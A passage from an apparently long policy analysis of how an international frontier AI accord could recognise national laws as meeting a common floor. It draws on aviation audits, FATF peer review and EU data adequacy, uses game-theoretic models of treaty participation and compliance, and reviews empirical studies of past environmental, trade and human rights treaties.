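An AI accord would also have trouble finding qualified peer reviewers. FATF can find anti-money-laundering officials in almost every government, but few governments have people who can judge whether a regulator has properly tested a frontier model. Most people with that expertise work for the developers or for the countries that host them.

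### Data protection: the EU decides alone

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies can send personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission has found that country's protection "adequate". The Commission makes this assessment itself, without a panel of peers or a joint body. It studies the country's privacy law, supervisory authority and rules on government surveillance, usually while negotiating with that country's government. The EU's data protection authorities then give an opinion, which does not bind the Commission, and representatives of the member states vote.

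The country under examination has no vote and can only change its law or go without approval. The Commission seldom announces a refusal, and talks either continue or lapse. Without approval, companies can still transfer data by signing standard contracts with extra safeguards, but this costs more and leaves them more exposed to legal challenge.

The arrangements with the United States show how this test fails. The Commission approved the first, Safe Harbour, in 2000. American companies joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that they would follow privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance, and Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in 2015. It held that foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to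 the EU's, and that the Commission had never properly established that American law met that standard.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and found it adequate in reviews in 2017, 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the court struck it down too, because American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and the official appointed to hear Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies.

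The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It rests on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and creates a Data Protection Review Court for complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed the following month. The General Court judged the framework on the facts as of July 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the American board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism programmes, which left it without a quorum in January 2025. A president can also revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

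The Commission had reasons to be lenient, since a refusal would have disrupted a great deal of transatlantic business and the United States was the EU's most powerful ally. The test was more than a formality because outsiders could challenge the Commission's findings in court. But the first wrong finding stood for 15 years and the second for four, and by then the data had already crossed the Atlantic. A wrong finding about frontier AI oversight that stood for four years would cover several generations of models.

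### California's clause on federal rules

SB 53's clause on "substantially equivalent" federal rules is the same kind of unilateral test on a small scale. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal rule as equivalent by adopting a regulation. The rule can be a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, and it need not require reports to be sent to California.

Two features of the clause are worth copying. First, it applies only to incident reports, so a developer that follows the federal rule must still meet SB 53's other requirements, including the safety framework. An accord could likewise recognise a member's law duty by duty. Second, breaking the designated federal rule also violates SB 53, so California can still punish violations. This partly solves the problem of a good law that its regulator fails to enforce. If the federal agency did nothing, the state could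 still act, at least against the large developers that its penalties cover.

But if reports went only to Washington, California might never learn that one was late. The office also compares only what the two rules require, and the clause does not require it to examine how well the federal agency does its job. The term "substantially equivalent" is also less clear than it looks. Suppose a federal rule had a deadline of 10 days but omitted models that deceive their developers. It would be stricter than California's on timing and weaker on coverage, and the statute has no formula for weighing one against the other.

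No designation under the clause is known. A designation requires a suitable federal rule, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law of that kind. The clause is useful as a drafting example, but there is no evidence yet of how an official would apply it to a rule that the White House or a large Californian employer badly wanted recognised.

### A central body that certifies states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. A state would have to show that it had written the standards into its law and could enforce them reliably. They suggest judging enforcement capacity by outcomes, as FATF does.

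The state would submit its statutes, its licensing rules and evidence about its regulator. One proposed set of standards would have a state license frontier models above a compute threshold, the firms that train them, and large data centres. A developer would describe its training plans and hardware to the national regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. States could choose other regulatory mechanisms if these met the standard.

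An uncertified state would face restrictions on trade in AI products and possibly on chip imports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar plan in which an international agency monitors national regimes and only countries with certified regimes may import the most advanced chips.

The strongest reason for certifying states is that it protects secrecy. National regulators would deal with local developers, so a government could join without opening its companies' laboratories to foreign inspectors who might take what they learned home. The governments that host frontier developers are unlikely to accept much more than this. Small states, by contrast, could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them and would only have to supply the legal penalties themselves. This would let a country with no AI specialists meet a demanding floor,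 although the organisation would then be certifying a system that relied on its own inspections.

Deciding who would run the organisation is much harder. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge over AI but largely coincide in aviation and civil nuclear power. They consider reserving board seats for the most advanced states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, as well as weighted voting and consensus. They argue that some important states may not take part without extra influence. That is probably true, but those states would then have extra influence over their own certificates.

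In the earlier hypothetical, country A does 60% of the world's frontier development. If A's regulator were weak, rejecting its law would set the organisation against its most important member and cut the other members off from most of the leading models. Every board member would therefore have a reason to find A's law good enough, while a small country with the same defects could expect a stricter reading. The proposal includes a permanent monitoring organisation, and according to the proposal, an independent secretariat appears to help such bodies stay credible. The secretariat would help more if it published its assessment before the board voted, so that everyone could see when the board had overruled it.

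### Sovereignty, speed and pressure

| Test | What it costs a state in sovereignty | Speed | Resistance to lenient or political findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and audit (ICAO) | Low to moderate: the state may keep a different rule if it discloses it, but must admit auditors | Slow: full audits can be many years apart | Fairly good: standard questions and public scores, though states can postpone |
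| Peer review (FATF) | Moderate: other governments judge the law and its results | Slow: an evaluation takes more than a year | Mixed: published reasons, but rivals and allies decide together |
| Unilateral decision (EU adequacy) | None for the judge, high for the judged, which has no vote | Often several years; withdrawal can be sudden | Weak when the Commission decides, strong if a court reviews it later |
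| Central certification (proposed) | High: a refusal could cost market access | Unknown | Depends on the board and on how independent the staff are |

Aviation's test looks the most resistant to political pressure because auditors answer hundreds of narrow questions, and it is difficult to skew enough of the answers to protect an ally. ICAO audited both China and the United States in 2024, and Russia has an open safety concern. Many auditors are on loan from national governments, so they are not wholly independent, but no single government decides a result. Diplomacy would have much more room to influence the result if auditors judged only whether a law was "adequate".

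The one real advantage of the unilateral test is that a government can start using it immediately, without anyone's consent. But it scales badly. If each of *n* members judged every other member's law, the accord would need *n*(*n* − 1) decisions, and they would certainly conflict. Ten members would need 90 decisions, compared with ten under a common examiner.

None of the existing tests is fast enough for frontier AI. A certificate that lasted until the next audit, perhaps a decade later, would be out of date long before it expired. The accord could give each certificate a fixed life of a year or two and require an early review if the state amended its law or cut its regulator's budget. Such frequent reviews would be expensive, but they are more practical here than in aviation because so few states host frontier developers. The examiner could visit those states often and the rest rarely.

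The best choice for an accord meant to begin soon is probably an audit like aviation's, with separate marks for law and results like FATF's, and a right of appeal to a panel that no member controls. Governments should also find this easier to accept because they would give up less sovereignty at first, though that has not been tested in the AI accords. Central certification could come later if the audits proved credible.

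### Law on paper and law in force

In the aviation scores for the end of 2024, the weakest of the eight elements worldwide was resolving safety issues, at 57%, followed by surveillance and qualified technical staff, each at about 63%. ICAO named the same three weaknesses for 2025. Many states can pass an aviation law, but fewer can keep enough qualified inspectors, and fewer still reliably make airlines fix the problems inspectors find.

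A single overall score can hide weak enforcement. In a hypothetical audit with 65 questions on laws, institutions and guidance and 35 on licensing, surveillance and enforcement, a state that passed all of the first group and none of the second would score 65%, not far below the world average, even if it supervised nobody. A recognition test for AI should therefore set a separate minimum for enforcement, so that good statutes cannot make up for failing it.

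Documents are also cheaper to check than practice. ICAO's experts can verify some corrections from headquarters, but ICAO limits this mainly to questions about legislation, regulations, policies and procedures. Checking practice requires a visit to the state. An examiner short of money will tend to focus on documents, and so will the state, because amending a regulation is easier than hiring 20 engineers.

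A state may be able to improve quickly. Omobola reports in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard that, according to the airport authority, a 2026 validation mission raised the country's score from 70.23% to 91.45%. Such missions check whether a state has corrected faults that auditors found earlier, so they are better at recording progress than at detecting new faults. Worldwide, ICAO's activities in 2025 identified 2,862 findings and closed 985.

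Even when auditors visit, a state can put on a show of compliance. ICAO recently trained more than 110 auditors for new questions on how states oversee companies' safety management, and it says the sessions covered how to tell whether a process is meaningfully applied or only formally exists. Frontier AI regulation badly needs people with this skill, because most of its current duties are to write documents, and a regulator can record that a framework exists without ever asking whether the developer follows it.

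### What an assessor of frontier AI would need to see

An assessor would start with the law, because its thresholds, its exemptions and when a deadline starts can each put it below the floor, as the side-by-side comparison of national laws showed. Most of the remaining useful evidence is in the regulator's files.

| Duty in the floor | What the statute can show | What the assessor would need from the regulator |
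|---|---|---|
| Covering every frontier developer | A definition with a compute threshold | A list of developers and training runs above it, checked against data-centre records |
| Reporting incidents | A deadline and an authority to report to | Complete files from first report to closure, compared with developers' own incident logs |
| Evaluating models | A power to demand or run tests | Past test results, the staff who ran them, and what changed afterwards |
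| Penalising breaches | A maximum fine | Orders, fines and cases dropped, with reasons |

The list of developers matters most, because a regulator cannot supervise a training run it does not know about. Belfield suggests that governments could require notice before a frontier training run, collect usage reports from the largest data centres and later inspect the centres to check those reports. An assessor could sample large data centres in the country and ask the regulator what had run there. If the regulator did not know, the assessor could learn very little from its incident statistics.

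Even complete incident records are hard to interpret. If a regulator received no reports last year, perhaps nothing happened, or perhaps developers hid what did. Fatal losses of control are also, one hopes, too rare to show whether a 15-day reporting duty works. The assessor would have to look at near misses, which the floor might not require anyone to report, or run an unannounced exercise in which a developer files a mock report late on a Friday and the assessor times how long it takes to reach someone who understands it. Many governments might fail such an exercise, since the World Internet Conference found that at most seven of 24 countries had reasonably stable reporting arrangements.

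Staffing is easier to measure. The assessor could ask how many people at the regulator can evaluate a frontier model without the developer's help, how many left for the industry last year, and whether the regulator has ever examined a model before its release or a model used only inside a company. Aviation's trouble with qualified staff suggests that AI regulators may struggle even more, since aircraft inspectors do not usually have job offers from companies as rich as the frontier developers.

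Secrecy limits these assessments because the evidence that would best prove good oversight, such as unredacted test results and details of how developers protect model weights, is also what a rival government would most like to read. ICAO publishes states' scores from its safety audits but keeps unresolved concerns from its aviation security audits on a restricted portal. An AI accord could similarly publish the marks and restrict the evidence to a small team with security clearance. Members outside the team would then have to trust its findings, and a government that disliked one could say that nobody was able to check it.

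## Why a state would join

A government that opens its regulator's files to an assessor gives up staff time and some secrecy. It will do so only if membership is worth more than everything it has to give up, and it would give up different things under a common floor than under a uniform text.

Let *g* be what a state gains by joining, compared with staying outside while the others go ahead. Let *d* be the strictness of its present law and *a* the cost of each added unit of strictness. Under a uniform text at level *s*, the state also pays *k*, the cost of replacing its own legal form, which includes repealing a statute, retraining a regulator and making companies redo their paperwork. It joins if

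g ≥ a·max(0, s − d) + k.

Under a floor at level *f* the state keeps its own form, but it pays *v*, the cost of proving that its law counts. It joins if

g ≥ a·max(0, f − d) + v.

Because of the "max", the strictness term is zero for a state whose law is already strict enough. If the two accords are equally strict, their strictness terms are identical and the totals differ by exactly *k* − *v*. The floor therefore wins over a state that would refuse the uniform text only if proving a law is less burdensome than replacing it and the state's gain lies between the two totals. A state with a larger gain would join either accord, and a state with a smaller one would join neither.

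This rule simplifies a great deal. It measures strictness on a single scale, although California's law is weaker than New York's on deadlines and stronger on whistleblowers. It also treats a government as a single, calculating decision-maker. The rule is useful for distinguishing the costs, but not for predicting what a particular country will do.

### Five invented states

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Five states each gain *g* = 5 from joining, with *a* = 1 and *v* = 1, and the drafters set both the uniform text and the floor at 6.

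| State | Present strictness *d* | Cost of replacing its form *k* | Total cost of uniform text at 6 | Total cost of floor at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Only B and E join the uniform text. Each tightens its law by one unit, so the accord adds 2 units of strictness. A, B, C and E join the common floor, which adds 4 units, including 2 from C and none from A. D joins neither. It has almost no law to replace, so being allowed to keep its own form of law gives it no extra benefit.

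Other levels give a more complicated picture.

| Level | Uniform text: members | Units added | Floor: members | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 3 | All five | 3 |
| 5 | B, C, D, E | 5 | All five | 5 |
| 6 | B, E | 2 | A, B, C, E | 4 |
| 7 | B, E | 4 | A, B, C, E | 7 |
| 8 | E | 3 | A, B, C, E | 11 |

A floor of 5 brings in D, so all five states join, and it adds 5 units of strictness, one more than the floor of 6. A floor of 4 also brings in all five states but adds only 3 units. At these two lower levels, the uniform text adds as much strictness as the floor. The only difference is that A joins under the floor, which would not require it to change anything.

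A's membership could still be valuable. Its promise would stop a later government from dropping below the floor. That is a real possibility, since New York cut back its 2025 bill before it took effect. If A also hosted most frontier developers, the accord's coverage would depend on A's membership.

From level 6 upwards the floor does better on both counts. A floor of 8 looks best, but it is risky because drafters do not know how much governments privately value membership. If the true gain were 3 rather than 5, only A would join at a floor of 8, adding one unit, while a floor of 6 would keep all four of its members.

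The burden of proving that a national law meets the floor also matters. If a demanding recognition test raised *v* from 1 to 4, C would refuse the floor of 6, and the accord would add 2 units, no more than the uniform text would. At *v* = 5, only A would remain.

### A lenient test is a lower floor

Suppose the accord sets the floor at 6, but the examiners accept any law at 4 or above. Each state then bears the same burden as it would if the floor were set at 4. All five states join and together add 3 units, although they are officially recorded as being at level 6. If the examiners had enforced the floor of 6, four states would have joined and together added 4 units.

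Leniency can raise the total instead of reducing it. If examiners were lenient by one unit, the 6 would become a 5, D would join and the total would rise to 5. But outsiders could not tell from the text which of these accords they had.

After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous accounting for "sinks", such as forests that absorb carbon (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). This raised participation but weakened the treaty's overall effect.

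### What the gain consists of

The gain *g* includes only what a state would lose by staying out. An accord can reserve some benefits for members, such as shared incident files or access to a market, but other benefits reach every country. If stricter rules prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, countries that refused to sign are spared too. A state may therefore value the accord highly and still have a small *g*. Penalties for staying out, such as trade restrictions or extra taxes, raise *g* directly.

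All five states in the example have the same gain, which is unrealistic for frontier AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join an AI treaty as a game between two states, one of which may be well ahead. The leader refuses if it has a good enough chance of winning the race outside the treaty, values winning highly and thinks a catastrophe unlikely. On assumptions the paper considers plausible, a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still do better to join. If joining is not in the leader's interest, the state that is behind could offer concessions. National implementation could be one of them, since it saves the leader *k* − *v*, but that saving is probably small compared with what a government thinks it would gain by winning.

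A common floor also solves only part of a problem that Thompson and Verdier identify in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Multilateral treaties offer every state the same agreement, however hard it is for that state to comply, so they give some states more incentive than they need. Separate bilateral deals fit each partner better, but each one has to be negotiated. A common floor with national implementation falls between the two, because each state can choose how to reach the floor, but D still has to move up five units to reach a level that A has already passed.

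### Shallow agreements

An accord can have many members, and even perfect compliance, yet change very little. The classic statement of this problem is *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). It was a response to scholars who observed that states generally comply with treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement mattered little.

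Downs and colleagues reply that a treaty's depth is a more useful measure than its compliance rate, because governments choose which treaties to write and tend to choose ones they can keep. They give the example of a school board member who finds that an orchestra with 75% fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than its rival. She decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

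In a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%, the benefit of a deeper treaty rises with the size of the tariff cut, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country must threaten to abandon the treaty for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to abandon it for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

The historical evidence is uneven. The SALT II arms agreement reduced some launchers and bombers while letting the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. Countries reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan for marine pollution by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. By contrast, the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40% without special enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that this counts as deep cooperation, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its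 forces anyway. Their doubt is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to measure an agreement's depth, since doing so means estimating what states would have done without it.

One of their cases is a problem for anyone who favours flexibility. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry a specified kind of ballast tank, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Requiring specific equipment thus worked far better than limiting results and, in the terms of the decision rule, made compliance very easy to prove.

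In the worked example, C does the most of any founding member under the floor of 6, so it has the most to gain by quietly going back to its old law. National implementation makes it easier to change legal form but does not reduce this temptation.

Downs and colleagues suggest, as one possible remedy, leaving out the states that would need to defect often so that the rest can set and enforce a higher standard. They do not claim to know whether governments have to choose between including more states and requiring more of them. Later researchers have tested that question statistically on past treaties.

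### Free riding

Since no world government can compel a state to join a treaty or obey it, the treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying. In both models of such treaties that Barrett (1994) analysed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, a treaty can do little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes the same prediction as either many countries promising very little or a few promising a lot.

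Economists usually model the decision to join an agreement in two stages. First some states form a coalition, then its members act in their joint interest while each outsider acts in its own. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this work, explains that two conditions determine the coalition's size: no member would gain by leaving (*internal stability*), and no outsider would gain by joining (*external stability*).

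An invented example shows why few states often join even when all would gain if everyone did. Ten states can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopter 2.5 and gives every one of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten adopt it, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But the stable coalition has only three members, each gaining 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so no member gains by leaving. A fourth state gets 3 by staying outside and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining.

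Now suppose national implementation cuts the cost from 2.5 to 1.5. The stable coalition shrinks to two, because two states can now profitably carry on without a third, and the third, knowing this, stays out. Governments presumably act less cynically than this, and the result depends on every state being identical, but it is still a real objection to the simple argument that lowering the cost of membership brings in more members. The five-state example doesn't show this effect because it holds *g* fixed whatever the other states do.

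States can also free ride within a treaty that everybody has joined. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett points out that states negotiating by consensus may secure full membership by asking too little of each member. He thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty may still be better than a narrow and deep one when the total cost of a public good falls as more countries help to supply it, as with cutting greenhouse gases. But he also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, because large gains tempt states to free ride and only stiff penalties would deter them. Such penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe.

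A later model gives somewhat more reason to expect wide participation. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* assumes that signatories cooperate only partly, and finds that a coalition can then start small and grow large. But the broad agreements in that model are shallow and don't last as long as narrow, deep ones.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so the central bargain has close to two players. Barrett notes that two patient players who expect to meet again can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, but three or more may not. An accord between the two countries would face less free riding than a climate treaty with 190 parties, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

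### Gilligan's objection

The supposed conflict between a treaty's breadth and depth may come from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a reluctant member then lowers the common level for everyone. If each state can have its own level, two committed countries can cut their pollution sharply while a third makes a small cut, and the third has no reason to want the other two to pollute more.

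In his model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate level for each member, and bargaining starts again unless every invited state accepts. In his numerical example, four states would each choose to pollute at level 1 if left alone, and a fifth at level 2, for a total of 6. Each wants the others to pollute as little as possible. A treaty among all five cuts the fifth state to 1.34, the proposer to 0.514 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.18. If the first four exclude the fifth, it stays at 2 and the three non-proposers cut only to 0.333 each, for a total of about 3.47. The three cut further when the fifth is included because its cut benefits them, and the proposer can ask for something in return.

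Gilligan suggests that the EU's partial move from harmonised rules to mutual recognition may have been a way to avoid the trade-off. Supporters of a common floor could cite him, since a floor looks like another way to avoid it, but the treaty he analyses has no common minimum.

In Gilligan's example, a common floor would be a cap on pollution. A cap of 1.5 would change nothing, since every member is already below it. A cap of 1 would make the treaty worse for the fifth state. Without the cap, that state's loss is 0.739, counting the squared distance of each state's pollution from the level it would prefer. Cutting its own pollution from 2 to 1 would by itself give it a loss of (2 − 1)² = 1, even if the other four stopped polluting altogether. It might still sign, because its loss with no treaty is 4. But it would do best if the other four cooperated without it, which would leave it with a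 loss of only 0.549. Gilligan rules that out by requiring unanimity, so a refusal delays the treaty for everyone. He acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state.

A common floor requires states below it to adopt an identical policy but lets states above it keep different ones. Gilligan's result applies fully only while the floor is below what the most reluctant state would accept anyway. In the five-state example, the drafters have to lower the floor from 6 to 5 to admit D. B and E then no longer need to change anything, and C needs to add one unit instead of two, so the accord gains a member but requires less of the others.

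The accord could recover part of what Gilligan offers by setting the floor at 5 and having B, C and E make individual binding commitments at 6. All five states would join, and they would add 8 units rather than 5. But drafters would have to negotiate those commitments one by one, and B might well ask why it should promise more than D.

Gilligan also recognises that the purpose of an agreement is sometimes to have every country follow a single policy. For example, the severity scale that OpenAI proposed for AI incidents would be useless if each country defined "level 4" differently.

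### Total effort and the least careful developer

Adding up units of strictness makes sense for risks that shrink as everyone's combined effort grows. AI-assisted fraud is probably one of these, since each additional developer that blocks it reduces it somewhat. Other risks depend mainly on the least careful developer, and economists call these weakest-link problems. If one company releases a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, its competitors' safeguards do little to protect anyone.

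The better floor for raising total strictness can be the worse one for a weakest-link risk. Without an accord, the strictness of the five states adds up to 22, and the least strict state, D, is at 1. The floor of 6 raises the total to 26 but leaves D at 1. The floor of 4 raises the total only to 25 but brings D up to 4. For a pure weakest-link risk, then, the floor of 6 achieves nothing, and neither does the floor of 8, despite its strong result on the total. The floor of 5 is best because it brings D up to 5.

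The uniform text at 5 brings D to the same level, which seriously weakens the case for national implementation. National implementation mainly attracts states with elaborate laws they want to keep, while weakest-link risks come from states with hardly any law. For D, proving that a law meets the floor is as burdensome as replacing it. Money, technical help or a penalty for staying out would give D a much stronger reason to join.

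Many real dangers fall between the two types. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a fifth has a 20% chance, with all the risks independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. Halving the risk from each of the four careful developers lowers that chance to about 22%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to about 14%.

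All this matters only if D has, or might attract, a frontier developer. Most countries have none today, but a strict accord gives companies a reason to move outside it. Barrett describes the same problem in environmental treaties, where production shifts to non-member countries, as "leakage". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination on AI does not require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps created by cross-border development and use. On that view, an accord can work with quite varied rules among its members, as long as rules outside it vary very little.

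With a weakest-link risk, a state that neglects safety endangers itself as well as everyone else, however careful the others are. A government that believes in the risk therefore has a reason to match the others' efforts without being forced. The accord still has to make joining worthwhile in some other way for governments that don't believe in the risk.

### Joining and then following the rules

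Barrett argues that if an accord can deter states from staying out, it can also deter members from breaking its rules. The worst thing a member can do is act like a non-member, so a penalty large enough to keep it in the treaty is also large enough to make it comply. This works when other states can see a breach. But a frontier developer might train a model secretly, and its government might ignore it, in which case the accord would have to secure compliance separately from participation.

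An informal model posted on an online forum in 2026 separates them. Its author has no formal training in game theory and used AI to check the calculations, and the numbers are illustrative, so it is useful as a clear piece of bookkeeping rather than as evidence. It concerns a developer rather than a state, but the logic is much the same. Membership is worth *V*, and following the rules costs *C*. A cheat gains an extra *G*, pays *H* to hide the breach, and suffers a sanction *F* with probability *p*. An honest member may also suffer the sanction by mistake, with a smaller probability *q*. Joining beats staying out if

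V − C − qF > 0,

and following the rules beats cheating if

(p − q)F > G + C − H.

A bigger sanction deters cheating but makes states less willing to join, because honest members fear being punished by mistake. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging states from joining. Reducing mistaken sanctions deters cheating and also makes states more willing to join. With the post's starting values, the sanction has to be between about 1.02 and 4.67 for states to join and comply.

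The post also assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the accord covers more of the frontier, counting only capacity that others can credibly verify. With a sanction of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only once coverage passes 36%, so no state wants to join first. Countries with no frontier developers could never reach that threshold by themselves, however many signed. A lenient recognition test would make the problem worse because it admits members whose compliance others can't credibly verify.

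*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets up a similar pair of conditions for two countries that agree to hold back on AI. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of *m* per month, and a country that secretly pushes ahead is caught within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The rate must be high enough to deter cheating, but monitoring also burdens both countries, and each accepts it only if cooperation with that burden is still better than an open race. In the paper's example, this limits *m* to about 0.056 findings per month, or one every 18 months. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window lasts about seven months or more. If a country could secretly pull ahead faster than that, any monitoring strong enough to deter it would be more than it would accept.

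Drafters who want more members will try to make *v* small. Some ways of doing this are harmless, such as shortening forms and removing duplicate audits. But part of *v* comes from the checks that let members trust one another, and cutting those makes membership less valuable.

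## What studies of past treaties found

Researchers have studied the records of past treaties to see whether demanding obligations and intrusive checks discourage governments from joining. Their studies offer only indirect evidence about the common floor, because they measure features that it shares with other designs.

### Environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. The researchers read each text and recorded whether it had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or a procedure for settling disputes. They estimated how ratifications varied with each feature, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

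In the table, each percentage compares a treaty that has the feature with an otherwise similar treaty that lacks it. The 95% ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Feature | Difference in ratifications | 95% range | Nearest equivalent in an AI accord with a common floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% | The floor itself, such as a 15-day deadline |
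| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% | Audits of national regulators |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% | Loss of a certificate or of market access |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% | An appeal against a finding that a law falls short |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% | Help with drafting laws or testing models |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% | The same help, for poorer members only |
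| Own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% | A permanent certifying body |

On these estimates, a treaty that would attract 60 ratifications without numerical targets would attract 42 with them, and about 75 if it also offered assistance to all members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

That conclusion is less secure for monitoring and enforcement. Both estimates are close to zero, but their ranges include a loss of a fifth of the members. The researchers also concede that many of these provisions may be little more than nominal, so governments may have had no reason to fear them. Governments would find it much harder to ignore an assessor who asked for unredacted tests of a frontier model.

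Dispute settlement clauses attracted members mainly when they sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Elaborate procedures inside the treaty made no significant difference. An AI accord's own appeal panel would be a procedure of this second kind, so the study gives little reason to think that the panel would attract members, and no sign that it would deter them.

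The table does not include national implementation as a feature. If a uniform text and a common floor both required incident reports within 15 days and both sent auditors, the study would code them identically. The 30% loss is therefore not an estimate of the effect of choosing a uniform text over a common floor. The treaties without numerical targets set vague standards or none, whereas a common floor can be as exact as a uniform text.

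The coding is coarse in other ways. It gives the Kyoto Protocol on climate and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer the same entry for every feature, although Montreal lets a two-thirds majority tighten its limits. The statistical model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto only because Montreal has been open longer. The researchers tried finer scales, but most treaties did not fit them and the coding became less reliable. Their data are public in the University of Oregon's *Dataset on Depth vs. Participation*, so others can test different coding choices.

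Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, instead of adding up each treaty's members. They found that "hard" treaties do deter ratification. Their measure of hardness includes procedures for resolving disputes, which the 2013 study found go with more members. The two results may be compatible, since a combination of features can deter governments even if one of those features attracts them. But together they make it difficult to claim that depth does not reduce participation.

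Spilker and Koubi also found that countries are less likely to ratify a treaty when their legislature must approve it by a supermajority. The United States has such a rule, since a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. If a common floor accepted existing American law, Congress would not have to pass a new statute, but the Senate would still have to vote on the treaty unless the president joined by executive agreement.

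### Escape clauses in trade

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a government put an extra duty on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices, if those imports harm a domestic industry. To impose these antidumping duties, a country needs a law and an authority that can investigate complaints. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) asked whether countries with both were more willing to join the trade regime.

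Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with antidumping laws were more likely to join the WTO, and the difference was statistically significant. These countries also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Joining the WTO also makes countries more likely to adopt antidumping laws, so Kucik and Reinhardt modelled the two decisions together instead of simply comparing countries with and without the laws. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of flexible accords, because flexibility went with both more participation and deeper commitments.

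Antidumping, however, differs from national implementation because it lets a government suspend part of what it promised when keeping the promise becomes too painful, which a common floor never allows. The equivalent in an AI accord would be a clause allowing a member to suspend incident reporting during an event such as a military emergency. Still, a country can use either kind of flexibility only if it has working national institutions.

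Governments use the escape clauses in their treaties. Jakubik and Piermartini (2019), in *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty*, studied how WTO members reacted to sudden surges of imports between 1996 and 2011. Members with tighter tariff commitments were less likely to raise tariffs and more likely to turn to contingent measures, such as antidumping duties. The paper estimates that members would be 4.5 times more likely to raise tariffs if they could do so at will. The commitments restrained members, but they still met some of the demand for protection through the permitted exceptions. Drafters of an AI accord could expect companies to put similar pressure on any exemption it contained, such as one for research or internal use.

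### Reservations to human rights treaties

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change how some part of it applies to that state. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as its own Constitution already forbade such treatment. The committee that monitors the covenant considered this reservation incompatible with the covenant's purpose, but the United States kept it and remained a party.

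This looks a lot like national implementation without the recognition test. The state's own law counts towards the treaty because the state has declared that it does.

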